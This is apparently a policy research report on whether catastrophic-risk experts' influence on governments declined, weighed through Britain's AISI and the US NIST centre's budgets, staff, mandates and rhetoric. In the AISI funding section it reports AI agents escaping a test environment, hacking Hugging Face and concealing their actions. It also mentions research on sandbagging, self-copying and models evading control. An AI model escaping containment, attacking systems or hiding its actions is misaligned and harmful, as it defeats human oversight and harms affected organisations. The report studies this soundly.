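# Measuring catastrophic-risk experts' influence on governments through budgets, staffing, mandates and official speeches

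## Who the experts are and what the four indicators count

Catastrophic-risk experts are people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass casualties or escape human control, and who advise governments on that danger. Some work in universities, others in non-profit research groups or in the companies that build the most capable AI models. In 2023 they gained unusual access to governments, and several countries soon set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. By 2025 many observers, including some of the experts, had concluded that this influence had collapsed. Four indicators bear on how that influence has changed: the institutes' budgets, their staff, their legal powers, and the words governments use about AI risk in official texts.

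*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out a sequence of three events in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. On 1 and 2 November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration. That month Britain opened its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of a taskforce that ministers had funded earlier in the year, and the United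 States announced a counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

### An epistemic community with disputed edges

The standard concept for a group like this is the epistemic community. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

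Catastrophic-risk experts fit most of this definition. They want to avert mass death and loss of control, believe that more capable models make both more likely, and want governments to test those models. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies the term to them. It traces the community to effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk, and describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Before any of the institutes existed, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's framework to AI researchers more broadly. It gave their access to top decision-makers as one reason to expect them to be persuasive, and noted doubts about how coherent the community was on military AI.

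The experts are weakest on shared standards of evidence. Researchers worried about existential risk built much of their intellectual life outside the universities, so other scientists do not always recognise those whom the field respects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* discusses the drawbacks of that choice. Sayash Kapoor led a section of the community's best-known document, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yet he rejects part of the community's causal account, complaining in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* of a "drastic shift" from evidence-based safety towards speculation about existential risk.

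Laboratory staff are one of three borderline groups. They know the systems best and often hold all the relevant beliefs, but their employers gain or lose from government decisions. Haas treated collaboration without a binding material interest as strong evidence of an epistemic community, which a company's own scientists cannot provide. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the Bletchley summit, reported a common suspicion that the big firms call for regulation because it keeps new competitors out.

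Campaigners may want exactly what the experts want, but Haas distinguished interest groups from epistemic communities. He expected members of an epistemic community to leave the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, and he did not expect this of an interest group. An organisation that exists to win a pause in AI training would struggle to meet the standard for an epistemic community.

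Martin calls national-security officials "securo-pragmatists" and counts himself among them. Like catastrophic-risk experts, they fear large cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons, but they regard these as separate, manageable problems and see extinction as a distraction. This overlap complicates all the later counts, because a government that pays for tests of whether a model helps people build a bioweapon may be following the experts' advice or that of its own security services.

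Defining the experts by belief and role is more practical than defining them by employer. This definition includes a company scientist who briefs ministers on loss of control. It excludes a campaigner who only mobilises the public and an official who accepts the cyber and biological dangers but not the larger argument. Haas never confined the concept of an epistemic community to natural scientists, and Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most later research had focused narrowly on scientists.

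### The peak-and-decline account

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht credits Sunak's repeated encounters with prominent safety advocates for the summit and for the British institute and its successors abroad. On this view, the approach worked because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and wanted somebody to explain it, and the explanation came with warnings. Later they thought they understood it well enough, and in the United States safety had come to be seen as Biden-era regulation.

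Most accounts of the decline start with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The term "AI safety winter", for what might follow, comes from *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, which Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They wrote that the summit sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and included no follow-up from companies that had promised, at Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, judging discussions of risk "not so much deprioritised as excised". He said that he, like many in the field, had underestimated how fast political priorities were moving.

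The fullest account came that August in Kraus (2025), *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. It began with a G7 statement on AI that never uses the word "safety", then covered NATO, the Munich Security Conference and stalled legislation in several countries. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit, and months later the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST had also told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Kraus listed counter-examples, such as joint testing by the institutes and new state laws in the US, but thought them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

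Nearly all of this evidence consists of words in titles, names, speeches and communiqués. Kraus allows that the British renaming might be seen as surface-level rebranding. Some of the evidence also concerns issues other than catastrophic risk. Kraus counts it as a retreat that the British institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. That change hurts researchers who study those harms, but it takes nothing from catastrophic-risk experts and may leave them a larger share of the institute's attention.

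Those who agree on the decline differ on its causes. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, mentions changes of government, more urgent priorities and a growing sense of competition. Kraus puts the Trump administration first, but points out that France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when it had a promising AI company to protect. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds an early sign of the decline at the Seoul summit, where innovation joined safety on the agenda.

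*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that the new names and the summit titles show a shift in the same direction, although each change has its own cause.

The peak-and-decline account is best treated as a hypothesis, because other observers doubt that the experts' influence peaked or that it later fell. In May 2024, when that influence should have been near its height, Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, was already unsure of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the same institutes and summits as proof that a fringe concern became a mainstream priority in under three years. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". This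 suggests the movement still had influence, though critics called the attack a distraction from public concern about AI.

### Influence and the chain from advice to effects

Influence here means a change in what a government does that would not have happened without the experts. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, similarly treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and the outcome. Both definitions depend on a counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly.

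The meetings in Leicht's claim about Sunak did take place before the AI summit, but they may not have caused it. ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI, and a prime minister looking for a world role for Britain might have held a summit anyway. Haas warned that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want. It is just as easy to miss influence that experts did have. Dür notes that a group can fail to get its way and still prevent something worse. If experts persuaded a government to freeze an institute's budget instead of closing the institute, the budget figure would look like a defeat for them.

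Many writers skip this step. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), for instance, cites the growing number of institutes and summits as examples of the safety community's success in influencing governance. The existence of these institutes does not show who caused them to be created.

A chain of events connects expert advice to any reduction in danger. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, divides the start of this chain into three steps: experts spread their views, gain access to decision-makers, and convince them. Her cases come from health technology assessment, the practice of weighing the evidence on treatments to decide which ones public money should cover. In Poland, advocates of the practice trained ministry officials, gained influence inside the ministry and won over the minister. Czech advocates pursued the same goal, but their country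 set up no such system. The later steps in the chain are a government decision, the money, people and legal powers to carry it out, and finally the effects. For example, an institute might test a model, or a company might fix a fault or delay a release, which may or may not reduce the risk.

The four indicators measure different stages between experts' advice and its effect on safety. Risk language in official speeches comes soon after the advice, because a minister can adopt the experts' vocabulary in an afternoon and drop it just as easily. Mandates record the government's decision and the powers that go with it. Budgets come next, and staffing follows because hiring takes months. None of the four indicators measures the private conversations in which experts first give advice or the safety gained as a result.

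In Haas's theory, the middle of the chain is especially important because experts who acquire bureaucratic power can make their influence last. But the theory also holds that bureaucracies work to preserve their own missions and budgets, so an institute's funding may continue long after the experts who inspired it have stopped influencing the minister.

### Terms for money, staff and powers

A one-off sum is money that a government commits once, often for several years, while an annual budget recurs. If a body receives £100 million to cover four years and then £30 million a year, the headline figure falls by 70 per cent, but yearly funding rises from £25 million to £30 million. Britain's first £100 million and the US institute's $10 million a year differ in the same way, so they cannot be compared directly. A budget in real terms is adjusted for inflation, while one in cash terms is not.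 If prices rise 3 per cent a year, a budget frozen in cash terms buys about 8.5 per cent less after three years.

American budget figures can be requests, authorisations or appropriations. A request is what the president asks Congress for, and it is not binding. An authorisation is a law that permits spending on some purpose, often up to a ceiling, but does not provide the money. An appropriation is the law through which Congress provides it. A large request is therefore good evidence of what an administration wants, but a poor guide to how much money an agency has.

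Headcount is the number of people who work for a body. Full-time equivalents adjust that number for hours worked, so two half-time employees count as two people but one full-time equivalent. Both measures may leave out contractors and staff on loan from elsewhere.

A statutory mandate gives a body tasks or powers through an act of a legislature, and a minister alone cannot remove it. A ministerial mandate comes from a decision by the executive, such as a British minister's announcement or a US president's order, and a successor can reverse it quickly. Ministers can create a body this way within weeks, which helps explain how two governments opened institutes in the month of the Bletchley summit.

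### What the account predicts for 2023 to 2025

If expert influence drove the indicators, peaked in 2023 and 2024, and had collapsed by the end of 2025, the record should look roughly like this:

| Indicator | Place on the chain | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Risk language | Between advice and decision | Catastrophic terms are common in late 2023 and rare by 2025, and they decline at least as much as terms for other risks |
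| Mandates | Decision and powers | Ministers narrow or withdraw the institutes' tasks in 2025; legislatures add no new powers and weaken or delay existing ones |
| Budgets | Resources | New money arrives in 2023 and 2024; annual funding then falls in real terms in the first budget a government sets after turning away |
| Staff | Resources in use | Numbers rise through 2024 and fall during 2025 as people leave and posts stay empty |

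"Collapse" should mean a real-terms funding loss of a third or more within two budget years, rather than a cut of a few per cent. The percentage fall should also exceed the parent department's, because a cut that hits every science agency equally reveals little about AI experts' influence. New funding decisions made in 2025 are a better test than total spending that year, which may include money the government promised in 2023.

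The indicators could also diverge. If catastrophic-risk language in speeches fades while budgets and staffing hold steady or grow, the account would correctly describe what politicians say but not what they fund. Haas's point about bureaucracies could explain this, as could security officials' separate interest in cyber and biological testing.

Timing can help distinguish the proposed causes of the decline in experts' influence. If Trump's return caused it, the decline should begin in Washington in early 2025 and reach other capitals later. If Leicht is right that the experts lost their advantage once politicians felt informed, it should be gradual and appear in most major AI jurisdictions, whoever governs them. If the cause was commercial interest of the kind seen in France, the decline should appear earliest where a government has a national AI company to protect.

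Not everyone who gave this account expected the low point to last. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a major AI security incident might raise concern again, and Whittlestone advised colleagues to have policies ready for such a moment. Growth in 2026 would therefore be evidence against a permanent collapse, but the claim about 2025 has to be judged by what governments decided that year.

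## Britain's AI Security Institute, from £100 million in 2023 to the 2026 Budget

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first government institute for AI safety, so it has the longest record for testing the account of a peak and a decline. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, describes AISI's primary role as testing new AI models for harmful capabilities before and after their release. AISI also does its own research on making models safer and pays outside scientists to do more. Until July 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and most of the public figures on its funding come from that department's spending plans.

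### The first £100 million

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million of start-up money for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Besides safety, ministers wanted the taskforce to build British capability in the technology, so that the country would rely less on foreign companies, and to try the models out in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The announcement set aside no separate sum for safety, so £100 million is an upper limit on what ministers intended to spend on it.

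The purpose then narrowed while the funding stayed the same. Over the summer the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused it on the dangers of the most advanced models, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. This change of purpose is better evidence of any expert influence in those months than the £100 million, which ministers had committed only a month after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and before the one-sentence statement on extinction.

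When ministers launched the institute, they promised to match the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money. The first £100 million therefore seems to have covered two financial years (April to March), 2023/24 and 2024/25. It was probably not split evenly at £50 million a year, because the taskforce had hardly begun to hire in the summer of 2023 and new bodies usually spend slowly at first.

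For 2025/26, DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI out of a research budget of £13.9 billion. The department published the figure in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit and the renaming, and called it "continued investment". The allocation is about a third higher than the earlier average of £50 million a year, but it may not have been an increase on the previous year. If the taskforce spent £34 million in its first year and £66 million in its second, which is plausible for a new organisation, funding stayed level, as ministers had promised. That split is a guess based on the £100 million total. A cut of a third is almost impossible, because AISI would have had to spend £99 million of the £100 million in 2024/25 alone.

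### The £60 million plan

In research budgets published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. This plan is a better test of the decline account than the April allocation, because ministers drew it up well after the Paris summit and had four new years of spending to decide.

Going from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27 is a cut of 9 per cent in cash. With the budget held at £60 million and prices rising 3 per cent a year, the real cut from 2025/26 would be 12 per cent in 2026/27, 14 per cent in 2027/28 and 19 per cent by 2029/30, when £60 million would be worth about £53 million in 2025/26 prices. With inflation at 2 per cent, the cut by 2029/30 would be 16 per cent. A falling budget fits the decline account, but these cuts are well short of a collapse, which would mean losing a third within two budget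 years.

Austerity across the department does not explain AISI's smaller budget, which makes the cut look more deliberate. DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow in real terms. UK Research and Innovation, which funds most university science, gained almost 5 per cent in cash terms in 2026/27. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk projects, went from £184 million to £220 million that year and was to reach £400 million by 2029/30. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the published table, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes were due to get less in 2026/27. DSIT attributed the fall in the EU contribution to the end of a temporary guarantee scheme and an automatic correction in the terms of membership.

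There is a milder explanation in a footnote, where DSIT described the £60 million as funding "to maintain current operations". This suggests that officials thought they were holding AISI steady. They also warned that the figures were a guide and that the department could move money between years and programmes. Still, a plan to maintain current operations until 2030, while AI models were becoming much more capable, shows little ambition for the body that tests them, though it doesn't show a government trying to get rid of it. The plan most closely matches the promise that ministers of another party made in November 2023, which it kept to within a few million pounds. This fits well with Haas's argument that experts make their influence last by winning a place in the bureaucracy.

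### The extra £120 million

The plan lasted a year, until the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

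The Treasury did not say which years AISI's £120 million covers. It is very unlikely to be an annual sum, because the same announcement promised £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs, and the Treasury would presumably have used those words for a much larger sum too. AISI's annual gain depends on how the Treasury spreads the total. The table adds the money to the £60 million a year that DSIT had already planned, on the assumption that this is what "additional" means.

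| Financial year | October 2025 plan | £120m over four years from 2026/27 | £120m over three years from 2027/28 | £120m over two years from 2027/28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £120m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £120m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £100m | £60m |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £360m | £360m | £360m |

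If all the money arrives by March 2030, AISI will receive half as much again as DSIT had planned. An annual budget of £90 million would be 36 per cent above the 2025/26 figure of £66 million in cash, and £100 million would be 52 per cent above it. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, £90 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £80 million in 2025/26 prices, a real rise of 21 per cent. The real-terms gain would disappear only if the money were spread over a very long period, such as ten years. The extra money would then come to £12 million a year, which would keep AISI's budget above £66 million in cash but not, by the end of the decade, in real terms.

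Between the two decisions, in the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, took several actions their operators had not intended. Rough describes the best-known case, in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. In September, Narayan (2026) reported to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI was among the organisations with such an incident to disclose. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested after the Paris summit that a serious incident might revive political concern, and the order of events in Britain fits that forecast.

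It is harder to say whose advice led to the increase. The Treasury listed AISI's £120 million under security, alongside £165 million for defences against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for other cyber defences. AISI received 29 per cent of the £415 million total. Ciaran Martin's securo-pragmatists would have supported every item. The increase is strong evidence that the government had not permanently lost interest in dangerous AI, but weaker evidence that catastrophic-risk experts in particular had regained their influence.

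### Staff, pay and computing

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. In its progress reports that year, the taskforce measured its growth by the combined years its researchers had spent at the frontier of the field, which rose from 50 in September to 150 by the end of October. These figures show rapid hiring of senior people but can't be converted into a headcount. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical staff.

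The next figure for technical staff, more than 100, appears on the AI Security Institute's *About* page and in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), where the department's most senior official, Emran Mian, listed the technical team's growth among the achievements of the year to March 2026. AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in about two years. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written when Beaumont was AISI's director, also describes a team that was still growing, but gives no number. All the evidence from 2025 is of growth, whereas the decline account predicts a fall that year.

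However, "more than 100" is only a minimum. AISI could have gone from 140 technical staff to 105, and the phrase would still be accurate. The figure also excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams, so total headcount is higher by an unknown amount. Nor does it separate permanent employees from people on secondment or consulting contracts.

In November 2026, a month after the chancellor had promised the extra money, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles. It also listed Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, two of the institute's best-known scientists, as its former chief scientist and former research director. The page shows vacancies at only one point in time, and organisations often recruit in rounds.

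AISI pays technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" to lift their pay above normal government rates. Its 2025 job advertisements offered total packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent, but calculates it on the base salary alone. For a £100,000 package with a £55,000 base salary, the contribution would be about £16,000 rather than £29,000. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

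These pay levels also show that AISI's budget and staff numbers are only loosely connected. A hundred people at the top of the advertised range would cost £14.5 million in salaries and allowances, or 22 per cent of £66 million. The rest has to cover pensions, taxes, non-technical staff, outside contractors, equipment and, by AISI's own figure, more than £15 million in grants to other researchers. AISI could therefore absorb a 9 per cent budget cut by reducing only grants and contracts, leaving the technical team untouched, or spend a large increase without hiring many people.

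The budget line also largely leaves out computing. AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. These are the AI Research Resource (a national network of machines for AI research) and a programme to build an even larger supercomputer. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* names one of the machines, Isambard-AI, which the government announced in September 2023 and which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. The £1.5 billion does not count as AISI funding, because it pays for facilities that many other researchers share. But priority access is valuable, and a government that had lost interest could have withdrawn it without changing the £66 million.

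### What the renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, explained the new name to Parliament on 24 February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also announced a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

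Loss of control remained a concern after the change, though a less prominent one. Citing the International AI Safety Report, Kyle said danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said Britain must not ignore such risks and that AISI would be critical to dealing with them.

AISI's later work is better evidence than what Kyle said. During 2025, according to Beaumont, its researchers built a benchmark to catch early signs that models could copy themselves, and tried ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. AISI's list of research areas still includes whether AI systems behave as intended, how people could control a system that does not, and whether a model could evade attempts to control it. These are the central concerns of catastrophic-risk experts. AISI also continued some research on social effects. Its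 scientists published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, which had more than 76,000 participants.

Kyle and Beaumont described the renaming slightly differently. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", while Beaumont wrote ten months later of a shift to a "more focused remit". Most of the evidence for a shift is AISI's addition of a team that studies fraud and child abuse. That team serves the Home Office's needs, so it has a stronger claim on politicians' attention than catastrophic-risk experts do, and under a flat budget it competes for money with work on loss of control.

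### An institute without a statute

Ministers created AISI by announcement. Parliament has never passed an act to establish it or give it powers, and it tests models because companies agree to let it. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes press reports of a bill that would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

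Rough records that no such bill had reached Parliament by October 2026. Parliament did pass the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used the power.

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government without saying yes or no. She described AISI as a research body for the most serious emerging risks, including those from autonomous systems, and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it. Two days later DSIT published the plan to fund AISI's current operations until 2030. Her answer and the plan suggest that the government was content to keep AISI as a research institute.

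Britain's record on mandates provides very little evidence that the experts' influence has declined. AISI had no statutory powers in 2023, so it had none to lose in 2025. The governing party's manifesto promised a binding law that ministers did not deliver, which suggests a limit to the experts' influence. But that limit already existed when the experts' access to government was at its height.

Because AISI had no statute behind it, it was easy to move when Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, announced that responsibility for AI strategy and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates the rest of government. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specified that AISI would sit in a new Office for the Prime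 Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would attend Cabinet.

Burnham could have closed AISI or folded it into a security agency by the same route, but he chose to bring it closer to himself. However, the new taskforce closest to AISI has a different purpose, which is to use AI for growth and better public services. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, warned that breaking up DSIT would create uncertainty and make its functions lose some focus, just as the department had recovered from an earlier reorganisation.

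The move does seem to have brought AISI closer to the prime minister. In late November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to Burnham, and Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people could control it, and said he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. His statement was very close to AISI's warning, although he and AISI may both have been responding to the same events.

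### Whether AISI is still fit for purpose

That autumn, critics began to ask whether a research institute that depends on goodwill was still enough. In the subtitle of *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for Parliament's *The House* magazine, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. She described its position as delicate because it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow louder.

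The oldest complaint is about access to models. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was worried by claims that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to this at Bletchley Park. Access had improved by March 2026, when Mian reported agreements with the major developers and tests of more than 30 advanced models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government.

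In July, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September he complained to its director that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. AISI's representatives did appear on 13 October, on the last panel of a hearing that also took evidence from former and current employees of the AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*). The delay coincided with the break-up of DSIT, which may explain some of it. But a body founded by statute would normally have written duties to report to Parliament, whereas Byrne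 had to rely on a letter.

Other MPs questioned the voluntary system as a whole. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. The fullest answer came in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but noted that AISI is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their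 deployment, and made recommendations on each.

The committee acknowledges the main difficulty with this remedy, which is that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by delaying its release there. The law also would not have bound the White House in September. AISI says that its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models, and they might share less with an inspector than with a research partner. But voluntary access failed as soon as a more powerful government objected, and a legal requirement would at least have given the companies a reason to refuse the American request.

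In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights was concerned chiefly with discrimination, privacy and redress, and complained that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. Kyle had excluded similar subjects from AISI's work, so strengthening AISI without changing its remit would do little to satisfy the committee.

Ministers have moved slightly towards the critics' position. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from loss-of-control risk and to find ways of reporting near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but none of these measures would give AISI its own statute.

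Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. It could make Inspect, its free testing software, a common standard and help set the requirements these firms must meet for sensitive government work. They also want it to research new fields such as verification, which means checking claims about how a company built or tested a system. They accept that helping the industry would take AISI beyond security research and need a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The chancellor's announcement had already listed technical standards among the purposes of the £120 million, so some of the new money may go to work that has more to do with industrial policy than with catastrophic risk.

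## The US centre at NIST and its $10 million a year

The US centre at NIST depended on Congress for money, whereas British ministers could promise AISI's first £100 million in an announcement. The US centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

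The institute's funding follows US fiscal years, which run from October to September and are numbered by the year they end. Fiscal 2024 had already begun when the institute opened in November 2023.

### Three years at the same figure

Congress gave NIST up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 to set up the institute, while cutting the agency's total budget by nearly 12 per cent, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Congress set no minimum, so NIST could spend less.

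For fiscal 2025 the Biden administration requested an extra $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI research, standards and testing. The institute was only one part of that work, so the full increase cannot be counted as a proposed addition to its $10 million budget. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, Robusto's memo for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, records that the Senate Appropriations Committee backed NIST's request in full. The House proposal would have given NIST as a whole $83.5 million less than it had requested.

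Congress never settled the disagreement. In March 2025 it carried over the previous year's funding levels and did not provide the $47.7 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows that the agency planned to spend $10.0 million of its base research funding on AI that year. This was probably the centre's budget, because FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the centre's funding at $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

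The House made its proposal in 2024, when Biden was still president and the experts supposedly had close to their greatest access to government. The House was holding down NIST's whole budget, so it may not have objected to AI safety in particular. Even so, the proposal suggests that the experts' success with the White House in 2023 never extended to the people who control federal spending.

In July 2024, the centre gained a second source of money when the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government, awarded it $10 million to support its growth (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund Announces Investments in Nuclear Safety and AI Governance*, 2024). The Institute for Progress, a Washington science and technology policy think tank, describes the award as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, while Democratic Representative Haley Stevens called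 it a one-time grant. Either way, the money was temporary, bringing the centre's resources to about $15 million a year for two years.

Fiscal 2026 was the first budget that the second Trump administration prepared from the start, so it's the fairest test of whether funding collapsed. NIST (2025) requested no programme increases anywhere in the agency. The administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $857.2 million to $707.2 million, but Congress gave them $843.9 million, a cut of less than 2 per cent. These figures come from *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

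In the statement that accompanied the law, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and up to $10 million on the centre, so the centre has no guaranteed minimum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording for both amounts, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) counts the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

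The centre's appropriation started at $10 million and stayed there, so the figures show no peak. With prices rising 3 per cent a year, $10 million in 2026 bought about 6 per cent less than in 2024, far short of the one-third loss that would count as a collapse.

### The request for 2027

In the spring of 2026 the administration changed course. Gates and Szakal's June *NIST Budget Update* shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, an increase of $17.0 million. The Institute for Progress gives the request as $27 million, with the same $11 million base but a $16 million increase. Rounding may explain the difference, because an increase of about $16.5 million could appear as $16 million or $17 million. NIST's figure is the better one to use because it comes from the agency's own budget director, but the centre's budget would more than double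 on either figure.

The $11 million base is $1 million above the ceiling Congress set for 2026, perhaps because NIST included higher pay costs or some of its general research money.

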